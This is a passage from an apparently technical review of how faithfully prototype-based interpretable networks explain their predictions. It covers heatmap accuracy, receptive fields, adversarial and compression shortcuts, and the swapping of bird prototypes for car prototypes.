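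DuplicPrototypes have the opposite effect on a short list, making the evidence look more varied than it is. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) compared all 9,000 pairs of same-class prototypes in a ProtoPNet for CUB. It found 63 identical pairs, and 93 pairs close enough in latent space to count as visually similar. Projection creates an identical pair whenever the same training patch is nearest to two prototypes. If a wing scores 3 against both prototypes and each has weight 1, the wing adds 6 to the class total and the explanation lists it twice. Both rows are accurate, but the auditor sees two pieces of evidence when there is only one.

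Text models have surplus prototypes too. In *ProtoryNet* (2020), which classifies a text by matching its sentences to prototypes, 92 of 200 prototypes never matched any sentence. Training keeps prototypes a minimum distance apart, so it can push the surplus ones away from all the data. ProtoryNet removes them and retrains the later layers. *Proto-lm* found a slight trade-off between variety and accuracy. When training pulled more prototypes toward each example, accuracy rose a little, but more prototypes shared their nearest training text with another prototype.

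Chen and colleagues prune ProtoPNet by removing prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes. These prototypes usually show background. Pruning them shortens explanations but doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts. If water appears almost only behind gulls, the nearest patches to a water prototype all come from gull photographs, so pruning keeps the prototype and an auditor can still find it.

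### Predictions with a remainder

A language model that generates text has to choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built such a model, called PRISM, with prototypes just before its output. Its backbone turns the preceding text into a vector z. PRISM compares z with all its prototypes by cosine similarity, keeps the k most similar ones, and adds them up, each multiplied by its similarity. The residual r is whatever part of z this sum fails to reproduce. An output matrix W converts both parts into scores for the next token:

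scores = W r + Σ aᵢ W pᵢ

Here pᵢ is an active prototype and aᵢ is its similarity to z. The equation always holds because the residual includes any error, so the fact that it holds is not evidence that the prototypes explain much. Ley and colleagues measured how much the prototypes and the residual each contribute.

The model tested had 124 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It had 1,024 prototypes, of which up to 16 were active at a time. The prototypes provided 94% of the support for the correct next token. Without the prototypes, the model's prediction loss rose by 8.08 from a base of 1.25. Without the residual, it rose by 0.64, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from about 29% to 15%. An explanation that omits the residual therefore leaves out something that matters to the prediction,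 even when the prototypes provide most of the support.

Shorter explanations leave more of the prediction to the residual. With at most eight active prototypes, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.95, compared with 0.20 when 64 could be active. Even 16 may be more than a reader wants to see. In one example, the model completes a sentence about something broken that can be fixed "with a little". The display shows four prototypes in detail, including one for set phrases that favors "bit" and one that favors "love" and "care". It combines the other twelve and the residual into a single column.

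PRISM also drops strict projection. Each position in the training text has only one next token, although the text could have continued in many ways. Ley and colleagues want a prototype to represent this range of continuations, so they treat it as the center of a cluster rather than a copy of one example. Two extra training terms keep prototypes and real token vectors close together. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the prototypes of their larger models scored between 0.94 and 1.00. The displayed contexts therefore still only stand in for the prototypes, as in the unrepaired text classifiers, but they are usually close to them.

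When Ley and colleagues trained the TinyStories model without the two terms, its closeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.18, but deleting the prototypes still raised the loss by 7.92, nearly as much as when the terms were included. A prediction can therefore depend on vectors that don't resemble any real example. Deleting the prototypes tests only their influence, so an auditor has to check resemblance separately.

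At 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM matched an ordinary model trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, averaging 49% on seven benchmarks. Ley and colleagues also tested whether prototypes can control behavior at this size. They chose 86 of 16,384 prototypes associated with sexual content and subtracted five times each one's normal contribution during generation. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while text quality hardly changed. This result shows that these prototypes can steer the output, but subtracting each contribution only once would better test whether they had produced the sexual content.

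These results depend on training the prototypes together with the model. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an already trained TinyStories model and adjusted only its last parts, the prototypes accounted for 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, and their closeness score never exceeded 0.47. An auditor who receives an ordinary language model can therefore expect this method to give a less complete account. Even in PRISM, the prototypes are used only after the backbone has run, so they can explain why "help" scored higher than "glue" as the next word, but not what in the preceding text activated the "help" prototype.

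## Does the highlighted region show what the score responded to?

When a prototype network displays a box around a bird's head, the auditor assumes that the head raised the similarity score. ProtoPNet makes this box by enlarging its 7 by 7 map of scores, which assumes that each cell describes the pixels at its own position. But in most networks that researchers have used, a cell can depend on the whole image.

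### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect its value. Each layer of a convolutional network computes a cell from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3. After two such layers a cell depends on 5 by 5 pixels, after three on 7 by 7, and the field grows faster when layers skip positions to shrink the grid. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) reports a receptive field of 427 by 427 pixels for ResNet-50, a common backbone. ProtoPNet's input images are smaller than that, at 224 by 224 pixels, and the block of pixels under one cell covers only 2% of the image.

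*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) calculated the receptive fields of the backbones used in earlier prototype networks. In most, the average feature-map cell could depend on 100% of the image. The lowest figure was about 70%, for VGG-19. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code computes receptive fields but never uses them.

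Enlarging the map could still work if each cell responded mainly to the pixels beneath it. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to prove that this is not guaranteed. The network's input is a 3 by 3 grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top-left corner. Each of its two layers copies the top-left value of a 3 by 3 window, which shifts the pattern one step down and one step to the right. The second layer also keeps only every other position, so the output is a 2 by 2 grid with the 1 at the bottom right. Enlarging this output highlights the bottom-right corner of the input, although only the top-left pixel had any effect.

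Trained networks show a milder version of the same problem. *FAME* (2026), which introduces a heatmap method, traced the cells of a 7 by 7 grid in ResNet-101 back to the pixels that influenced them. Some cells depended on a small area, such as a bear's ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the center of the face.

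### How far the heatmaps miss

To measure the error, Xu-Darme and colleagues compared three ways of ranking pixels by importance to a similarity score. The usual method enlarges the score map. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) passes the score backward through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels. Unlike enlargement, SmoothGrad and PRP take the backbone's computation into account.

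The test masked the top-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the score remained at the original cell. A better ranking makes the score fall faster, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. Enlargement had the largest area for both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on birds and on cars. For ProtoTree's matches in bird photographs, the area was 190 with enlargement, 164 with SmoothGrad and 130 with PRP. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the areas were closer together, at 142, 132 and 121. ProtoPNet's bird photographs were cropped, so even a random guess was likely to hit the bird.

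Xu-Darme and colleagues then counted the matches that seemed to lie on the background, defined as those with less than 5% of their highlighted pixels on the bird.

| Network | Backbone | Enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who trusted ProtoTree's own pictures would conclude that half of its matches were on the background, but PRP placed almost none there. The share of ProtoTree's prototypes that seemed to show background fell from 35.4% to 0.5%, or a single prototype, with PRP. Imprecise boxes can also cause the opposite error by hiding a network's reliance on an artifact such as a watermark, according to earlier work that Xu-Darme and colleagues cite.

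Wolf and colleagues found a much larger gap with a related test. For each prototype, they used the training image that projection had copied it from, so the distance between image and prototype started at zero. They then removed pixels in order of assigned relevance and summarized how far the distance rose. On CUB, the result was 0.0004 with ProtoPNet's maps and 3.7 with approximate Shapley values, which credit each pixel with its average effect when added to every possible set of other pixels. The Shapley result was more than 1,000 times larger on birds, dogs and chest X-rays.

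Methods that follow the computation did better in both experiments, but by very different margins. One possible reason is that Shapley values pick out scattered pixels, and deleting scattered pixels may disturb a network far more than deleting a compact region of the same size. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited their deletions to 2% of the image to avoid feeding the networks unnatural inputs. The ratio of 1,000 is therefore weak evidence about the size of the error in ordinary use.

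Carmichael and colleagues instead started from an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in order of relevance until the similarity score recovered. Their own maps assign each cell's score to its exact receptive field. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the score recovered after 73% of the pixels were restored using these maps, 98% using enlargement, and 100% using PRP, the best method in most of the comparisons by Xu-Darme and colleagues. With the smaller ResNet-18, the figures were 4% for the exact maps, 97% for enlargement and 25% for PRP. PRP is therefore not a dependable standard for every network, and an auditor who replaces one heatmap with another should test the replacement on the model being audited.

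Carmichael and colleagues conclude that earlier prototype networks match prototypes to the entire image instead of to parts. A cell can depend on the entire image, but some pixels matter more than others. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that PRP ranked highest, the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes collapsed once less than 2% of the image was gone with ResNet-50, and about 7% with VGG-19. A good heatmap can therefore highlight a small region that contains most of the evidence for one score, but it cannot rule out a contribution from the rest of the image. An auditor has to rule that out before concluding that a model does not use the background.

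More faithful maps can also be harder to read. The Shapley maps of Wolf and colleagues covered most of the image, including large areas of background. On chest X-rays, nearly all of ProtoPNet's boxes lay outside the body, where they would be no use to a doctor. The Shapley maps included the lungs, but they also showed that every prototype encoded general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

### Changing what lies outside the box

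If the box contains the evidence, changes elsewhere in the image should leave the score alone. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, built a set of tests on this idea. The software alters only pixels outside the highlighted region, searching for changes that disturb the network, and then takes four measurements:

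- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's similarity score falls.
- Location change is how far the box moves.
- Rank change is how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one.
- Accuracy change is how much classification accuracy drops.

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, report these results for several networks, including two versions of their own.

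| Network | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9 | 21.7 | 1.3 | 85.4%, 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 83.7%, 67.2% |
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.8 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 87.9%, 86.2% |
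| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.1 | 20.3 | 0.2 | 85.2%, 84.9% |

ProtoPNet's scores fell by nearly a quarter although the pixels inside the highlighted boxes had not changed. The software searches for damaging changes, so an ordinary change of background would probably lower the scores less. But even one such case disproves the claim that only the highlighted region affects the score.

The measurements can also give conflicting results. InfoDisent's boxes and scores hardly changed, but its accuracy fell by 16 points, the largest drop of any network in the table. An auditor who measured only box position would have rated it the most reliable.

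ProtoQuant is designed to keep the scores steady. It leaves a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a fixed set of prototypes that represent the vectors the backbone produces. It then scores each cell by softmax membership, as PIP-Net does. This probably accounts for some of the steadiness, because a membership close to 1 can stay there even when the underlying similarity changes. The design doesn't restrict which pixels a cell depends on, and the transformer version's boxes moved almost as far as ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to the method of drawing the boxes, but the auditor has only those boxes to rely on.

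ProtoQuant's accuracy depends on having many prototypes. On CUB, it reached 87.8% with all of them but 67.2% when each class could use only its ten most heavily weighted ones. Further training with that limit raised accuracy to 86.1%.

### Landing on the same body part

Researchers also check whether a prototype's box contains the same body part across photographs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, defined two scores for this, using the body parts marked in CUB. Researchers usually draw a 72-by-72-pixel box at each match and record which marked parts fall inside it. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes for which a single part, such as the bill, is in the box in at least 80% of the photographs where that part is visible. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which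 adding random noise to the photograph does not change which parts are in the box.

Both scores depend on how the software converts cells into pixels. Carmichael and colleagues raised the consistency of one VGG-13 network from 48.1 to 66.9 just by replacing enlargement with their exact mapping. They also criticize the fixed box for staying the same size whatever the receptive field. Comparing scores between papers is also risky, since published consistency scores for ProtoPNet range from 2.5 to 28.3, depending on the backbone and the details of the test.

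*OPAL* ranked second among seven networks on both consistency (50.5) and stability (75.9). LucidPPN had the highest consistency (71.2), and PIP-Net had the highest stability (89.7). OPAL gives each class five fixed prototypes, one per output channel. The channels compete at every cell through a softmax, and each prototype takes its score from a single cell. Removing both the softmax competition and the single-cell scoring lowered consistency to 40.3 and stability to 65.1, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

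OPAL's repair did not reduce accuracy on CUB, where OPAL was 1.4 points more accurate than the same backbone without prototypes. However, it drops projection. Each prototype is a fixed direction in latent space, and the displayed patches only illustrate it. OPAL also converts the winning cell into a patch by simple rescaling, which repeats ProtoPNet's assumption about position. The paper calls this patch the exact evidence for the score. The cell is exact evidence, but it may depend on pixels outside the patch.

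High consistency would not show what the score responded to either. Software that always drew its box around the bill would score perfectly on both measures, whatever the network used. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) introduces PACE, a method for locating abnormalities in X-rays, and compares PACE's maps with the effect of covering each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. On all three network architectures, PACE matched these effects less closely than an ordinary class activation map did. The paper concludes that PACE locates abnormalities but does not explain the classifier.

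An auditor can apply the same covering test to a prototype's score. Covering the cells of a 16 by 16 grid one at a time takes 256 extra runs of the network per photograph, which is practical for the few decisions that matter most. The test can still miss evidence that appears in several places, because covering one cell leaves the other copies visible.

### Smaller receptive fields

A more thorough remedy is to build the network so that a cell cannot depend on distant pixels. Carmichael and colleagues did this in PixPNet by cutting standard backbones off at an earlier layer, and tested it on uncropped CUB photographs.

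| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 100% of the image | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16 | 53% | 79.8% |
| VGG-13 | 10% | 75.3% |

Reducing the receptive field from the whole image to about a tenth of it lowers accuracy by roughly six points. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly matches parts of an image, but that description does not fit their most accurate version, whose cells can still depend on every pixel.

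Djoumessi and colleagues went further with Proto-BagNet, in which each cell depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. They trained it to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. The network has ten prototypes and averages the five best matches for each, so at most 50 small patches, or 22% of the scan, determine the result. Masking everything else hardly changed how well the model separated diseased from healthy scans (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect, went from 0.9916 to 0.9918). Masking the patches that matched disease prototypes instead lowered the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans by 0.42 on average.

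Even though Proto-BagNet has a small receptive field, its boxes again covered the whole retina when Djoumessi and colleagues drew them with ProtoPNet's 95th-percentile rule. The explanation became precise only when they instead displayed the receptive field of each best match.

Proto-BagNet found 94.0% of the 248 diseased scans in the test set, compared with 99.6% for ProtoPNet, so it missed about 15 scans instead of one. Drusen are also a favorable case for Proto-BagNet, because a whole deposit fits into one patch. A network could not judge the proportions of a bird or the shape of a lung from a single patch of this size.

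When the highlighted location is reliable, it can reveal that a model is using the wrong part of the image. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined a network that predicts named attributes, such as wing color, before it predicts the species. Its cells also had receptive fields of 33 by 33 pixels. The network often predicted attributes correctly while its strongest response was away from the right body part, with a bias toward the head. Training with attribute labels for each photograph, instead of one list per species, raised the share of responses close to the right part, under a strict distance limit, from 42% to 48%. Because the receptive fields are small, the misplaced responses are evidence that the network infers one attribute from the appearance of another part. With large receptive fields, an auditor could have dismissed them as heatmap errors.

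### Isolated parts

Vision transformers need a different repair. ProtoViT outlines its matching patches sharply, but attention layers may already have mixed information from the whole image into those patches' vectors. To measure this leakage, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, encoded each region that a network highlights as evidence with the other patches removed, then classified the image as before. The table shows accuracy on CUB. All the networks, including ProtoPNet, have transformer backbones.

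| Network | Original | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The trained network has never processed isolated regions, so part of the initial drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar input instead of missing evidence. Retraining the last layers distinguishes these two causes. PDiscoFormer regained almost all of its accuracy after retraining, so its regions contained enough information even though the original network had not relied on them alone. The other three models stayed 29 to 67 points below their original accuracy.

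A test on the pixels supports the same conclusion. Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a region with the image's average color and measured how much evidence the network still credited to it. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT each retained more than 80% of the evidence. An auditor would see a wing listed as strong evidence even after it had been painted over.

The researchers' own network, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts and encodes each one using only its own patches. It then compares each part with every class's prototype for that part. Because some evidence depends on combinations of parts, the network also encodes each of the 15 possible pairs and lists them separately. The total score for a class is the sum of its part and pair scores. Each part's listed contribution predicted the effect of removing that part from the image well, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at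 most 0.34 for any rival.

In a swap test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of an image with the same part from an image of another class. The score for the new part favored the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases on the fine-grained datasets, and the original class in at most 0.5%. The scores of the other parts moved by no more than 0.044. An auditor can therefore edit one part and attribute the change in score to that part, which is impossible when every region contains information about the others.

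IsoPartFormer also scored 67.8 for consistency and 93.4 for stability, against 63.0 and 79.3 for the strongest other method in the comparison. These figures show that its parts cover the same regions across photographs. The removal and swap tests are better evidence of faithfulness, because they change the image and measure the response.

Isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points compared with the same model using full attention. The larger version still reaches 91.9% on CUB. Explanations become more complicated because the network gives each pair a single score and does not divide it between the two parts.

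A more important limit for auditors is that IsoPartFormer first separates the bird from its surroundings and classifies only the bird. Water in the background can't contribute directly to a score, so the design prevents this shortcut instead of revealing it. The separation step relies on features from a pretrained transformer, which the guarantee does not cover. The repair also produces a new model, so an auditor who has to examine an existing transformer can use the isolation test to discover that its boxes are unreliable, but not to obtain reliable ones.

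### From location to property

Suppose an isolated network gives a high score to a yellow, streaked belly, and tests confirm that the score depends only on the belly. The network may have responded to the color, the streaks, the outline or some combination. The swap test does not distinguish these possibilities, because it changes all three features at once.

A small patch limits which features the score could have responded to, but doesn't identify which ones it did respond to. An ophthalmologist who looked at Proto-BagNet's five disease prototypes recognized drusen in all of them, and described one as soft drusen and another as drusen with thinning of the layer above. Her descriptions show that the patches make sense to an expert, but not that the network distinguishes them by softness or thinning. Xu-Darme and colleagues similarly argue that a network classifying birds may focus on the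 bird and still base its decision on abstract features that people cannot interpret.

Knowing the location is enough for some audits. If changing the water never alters any score, the auditor can conclude that the model didn't use the water in the photographs tested. But a shortcut can also be inside the highlighted region, for example if one species always appears in evening light or in heavily compressed files. To find it, the auditor has to keep the region fixed and change one property at a time.

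## Does what looks alike to a person count as alike for the model?

A prototype explanation shows two image patches side by side, and the viewer has to decide what they have in common. If both patches show a bird's head, an auditor will probably conclude that the network responded to the head. *This Looks Like That… Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) argues that such conclusions require that a ProtoPNet give two patches a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a person.

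If high similarity scores always go with visible resemblance, an auditor can tell from the pictures what a prototype detects. If the converse holds, so that things that look alike always score high, the auditor can predict how the network will treat a new photograph that looks the same. Hoffmann and colleagues tested each assumption with an experiment and found that neither holds.

Even a network that passed both tests could mislead an auditor. Suppose every red-footed bird in a dataset has webbed feet. A person who compares feet by their webbing and a network that compares them by color would agree on every pair of patches until a bird with red, unwebbed feet appeared. The equivalence is necessary for reading the pictures correctly, but not sufficient.

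### Moving a match with invisible noise

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB, each with a different backbone. They chose photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then used an optimization procedure to change the pixels so that the prototype's score fell at the head and rose somewhere else, such as the stomach. Each color value changed by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

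After the change, the head prototype matched the stomach. In one example, this match scored higher than the original match with the head. The experiment covered only photographs that the network still classified correctly, so an auditor could not detect the problem from the predicted label.

The researchers tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They could move at least one of the five matches in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, because a photograph counts even if the other four matches cannot be moved.

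*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) traces such failures to the encoder. An unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small change in an image into an arbitrarily large change in its latent vector. The prototype layer still measures the distance correctly, but the distance no longer reflects anything visible.

This experiment shows that a high score against a head prototype doesn't prove that the network detected a head. It doesn't measure how often prototypes mislead people in practice, because ordinary photographs don't contain optimized noise.

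### Compression as a hidden cue

The other experiment needs no attacker. It uses JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail and leaves faint artifacts in the image. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed every photograph of 100 species, chosen at random from 200, and trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together. Compression became a shortcut because it indicated whether a bird belonged to one of those 100 species.

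The researchers then gave the networks test photographs of the compressed species, first with compression and then without. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart, but the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without compression. The ranking also changed, with different prototypes scoring highest. Accuracy on the whole test set fell as well.

| Backbone | Test set compressed like the training set | Original test set |
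|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The researchers compressed photographs of only 100 species, so about half of the photographs are identical in both test sets. The entire drop in accuracy therefore comes from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 71 points with ResNet-18, 72 with ResNet-34 and 63 with VGG-19.

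This result should worry an auditor more than the moved match. The explanation would show two heads of the same species side by side, with a high score, and the auditor would see nothing wrong. But the prediction depended heavily on compression, which the explanation doesn't show. Checking the location would not help, because the compression artifacts are inside the box with the head.

The situation is also realistic, since training images often come from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound scans could have similar effects. For example, if one hospital supplied most of the scans of sick patients, a network could learn to recognize that hospital's scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues consider medical images riskier than bird images because people are worse at spotting an implausible match in them.

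Such omissions can also be deliberate. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show in *Birds look like cars* that someone who controls training can make a prototype explanation leave out the real cause of a prediction.

### Which property drives a match

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* offers a way to measure why two patches match. The method alters one visual property of a photograph at a time and records how far the similarity score falls at the original location:

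- For hue, it shifts the colors, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
- For saturation, it blends the photograph with a gray version of itself.
- For contrast, it blends the photograph with a uniform gray.
- For shape, it warps the photograph along a wave.
- For texture, it smooths out fine detail but keeps the outlines.

A large fall means the property mattered for this match. The five alterations are comparable in strength because each moves the latent vectors of the training images by the same small distance on average.

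The method describes a prototype in general by averaging the drops in score over all training photographs, weighting each photograph by its original score. Suppose one photograph scores 6 and loses 2 points when the hue changes, while another scores 0.5 because it doesn't contain the part, and loses nothing. The plain average is 1, but the weighted average is 1.85, which is closer to the drop for the photograph that contains the part.

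In a ProtoPNet trained on CUB, the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely from prototype to prototype, while saturation and contrast usually had modest effects. Several prototypes did not detect what their pictures suggest.

| The picture shows | A person might assume | The measurements point to |
|---|---|---|
| Red webbed feet | The webbing | The red color |
| A red eye | The red color | Dark and light stripes around the eye |
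| Green, spotted plumage | The green color | The dotted pattern |

Matches in photographs of other species supported these readings. For example, black-eyed birds with stripes around the eye also scored high on the "red eye" prototype.

Prototypes that look alike can also depend on different features. Four prototypes of the white pelican look much alike, but one depends mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture. A single prototype can match different photographs for different reasons. One prototype depended most on shape overall but matched some photographs because of their hue, texture or contrast. An auditor who examines one decision therefore needs the measurements for that photograph as well as the prototype's average.

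Nobody has a ground truth to check these measurements against. The paper compares importance scores from training photographs with those from test photographs and reports no significant difference. But the p-values it cites are tiny, and in the test it uses, a tiny p-value normally indicates a difference. The matches in other species are better evidence.

The method also covers only the properties on its list, and these can overlap. The paper acknowledges that smoothing away texture slightly changes shapes. Smoothing would probably also remove compression artifacts, so a network that relied on those artifacts might show a high importance for texture, and an auditor would conclude that it relied on plumage.

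### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek tested how much a network's accuracy depends on what its prototypes depict. They trained ProtoViT with three backbones to classify the birds in CUB. They then replaced each prototype with the patches that had the most similar latent vectors in a collection of car photographs, and retrained the last layer, which weights the scores. They repeated the procedure with photographs of 13 bird species that do not occur in CUB.

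| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The most accurate backbone lost only 1.5 points when switched to car prototypes, about as much as when switched to unfamiliar birds. The smallest backbone lost 6.7 points.

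The resulting explanations look absurd. In one, the main reason for predicting "least auklet", a small seabird, is that the bird's eye resembles a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes match black wings with black car doors, or a bird's belly with a headlight. These explanations fail because the resemblances tell a person almost nothing. They are otherwise accurate, since each displayed car patch is the prototype that the network uses, and the scores and weights produce the prediction.

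This result may mean that the prototypes serve only as reference points for locating an image in latent space, and that what they depict hardly matters. It may also be explained by the retrained weights. Accuracy fell as Baniecki and Biecek replaced more of the prototypes, and they used retraining to correct the errors. This suggests that the car patches were not interchangeable with the bird patches under the original weights.

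A small example shows how new weights can compensate. ProtoViT uses cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their entries. Suppose latent space has two dimensions and a patch of the photograph has the vector (x, y). A bird prototype at (1, 0) gives it a score of x. Now replace that prototype with two car prototypes:

| Car prototype | Score | New weight | Contribution |
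|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8x + 0.6y | 0.8 | 0.64x + 0.48y |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6x − 0.8y | 0.6 | 0.36x − 0.48y |
| **Total** | | | **x** |

The two car scores together reproduce the bird score exactly, whatever the car patches show. A network with 2,000 prototypes can form many such combinations. In ProtoViT, the combined scores would only approximate the bird score, because each prototype can match a different part of the photograph.

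The two readings are therefore compatible. The latent vectors contain the information, and many different sets of examples give access to it, so the weights can compensate. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network's prototypes mean what they depict. The experiment is weaker evidence about a normally trained network, whose prototypes come from the right species and may well detect recognizable parts. But if someone had swapped in patches from other birds, an auditor would have little chance of noticing, because the pictures would look plausible and accuracy would be only slightly lower.

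Experiments on handwritten digits also suggest that the prototype vectors matter little by themselves. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) fixed the prototypes of one network at random values before training. The network was about as accurate as one with learned prototypes. Its encoder and decoder adapted to the random vectors during training, so the vectors decoded to sharp pictures of digits.

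A recognizable picture can still mislead people about a prototype's role. García-Cuesta and colleagues also trained a network to separate zeros from all other digits, with 99.83% accuracy. One of its prototypes looked like a clear zero, and the 12 test images closest to it were all zeros. However, its weights were 66% for "other digits" and only 34% for zero. A person would see the same resemblance to the prototype that the network measured, but couldn't tell from the picture alone which class that resemblance supports.

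### Remedies that describe the mismatch

Showing several examples can make it clearer what a prototype detects. In ProtoConcepts, Ma and colleagues replaced each prototype vector with a ball in latent space. Every patch inside the ball gets the same score, so all the training patches in it illustrate the prototype equally accurately, and the network doesn't need projection. Accuracy on CUB hardly changed. With a VGG-19 backbone, for example, it was 77.9%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary ProtoPNet.

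For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single picture shows a red throat, which suggests that the network responds to red. ProtoConcepts gives several pictures that all show a gray head and a white breast, but the throat is red in some and gray in others, so the prototype seems to represent something broader. In a user test, people guessed which of two species the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with several pictures and 51.5% with one, where chance was 50%.

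More examples help only if they differ in the properties that don't matter. If every patch in the ball came from a compressed photograph, a viewer could look at all of them without suspecting compression. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to infer the common property themselves.

Measuring hue, shape and texture narrows down the type of property that matters, but as Ma and colleagues point out, learning that texture matters doesn't tell anyone which texture. Examples illustrate the property, so the two approaches complement each other. Both help an auditor discover a mismatch between the network's similarity and a person's, but neither reduces it.

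### Remedies that change what counts as similar

To fix the compression problem, Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species, so that compression no longer predicted the label. With ResNet-18, accuracy was then 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one, which reduced the gap from 35 points to less than two. The similarity scores also became steadier, though compression still affected them somewhat. This repair takes little effort, but the builders have to suspect compression before they can make it.

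PIP-Net applies the same idea to a wider range of changes. Nauta and colleagues pretrained it on pairs of altered versions of the same image, choosing alterations that leave the two versions looking similar to a person. They conclude that PIP-Net closes the gap between latent and visible similarity. Their main evidence is purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same body part. On CUB test images, average purity was 0.93 for PIP-Net and 0.46 for ProtoPNet.

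However, those two networks had different backbones. When PIP-Net used a ResNet backbone, as ProtoPNet did, its purity was 0.65. After pretraining alone, purity was 0.29 with ResNet and 0.60 with the newer ConvNeXt backbone, so the later training with species labels raised it considerably. Like the consistency score, purity doesn't show why the patches match. A network that recognized bills only by their color could reach a purity of 1.

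Later work found mismatches in PIP-Net too. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes without a clear meaning, such as one that combines throats and heads of different colors. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then gave them photographs of birds. The networks accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar input and never abstained. Nobody had altered the photographs to look like lesions or bones, so the failure occurs with ordinary images as well as optimized noise. Nauta and colleagues had reported a much lower rate for a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs, which accepted 12.9% of bird photographs.

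Adversarial training adds harmful noise to the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it made it much harder for noise to change the matches, but greatly reduced accuracy.

| Backbone | Photographs with a movable match | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5%, reduced to 34.0% | 75.8%, reduced to 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0%, reduced to 27.0% | 79.6%, reduced to 58.8% |

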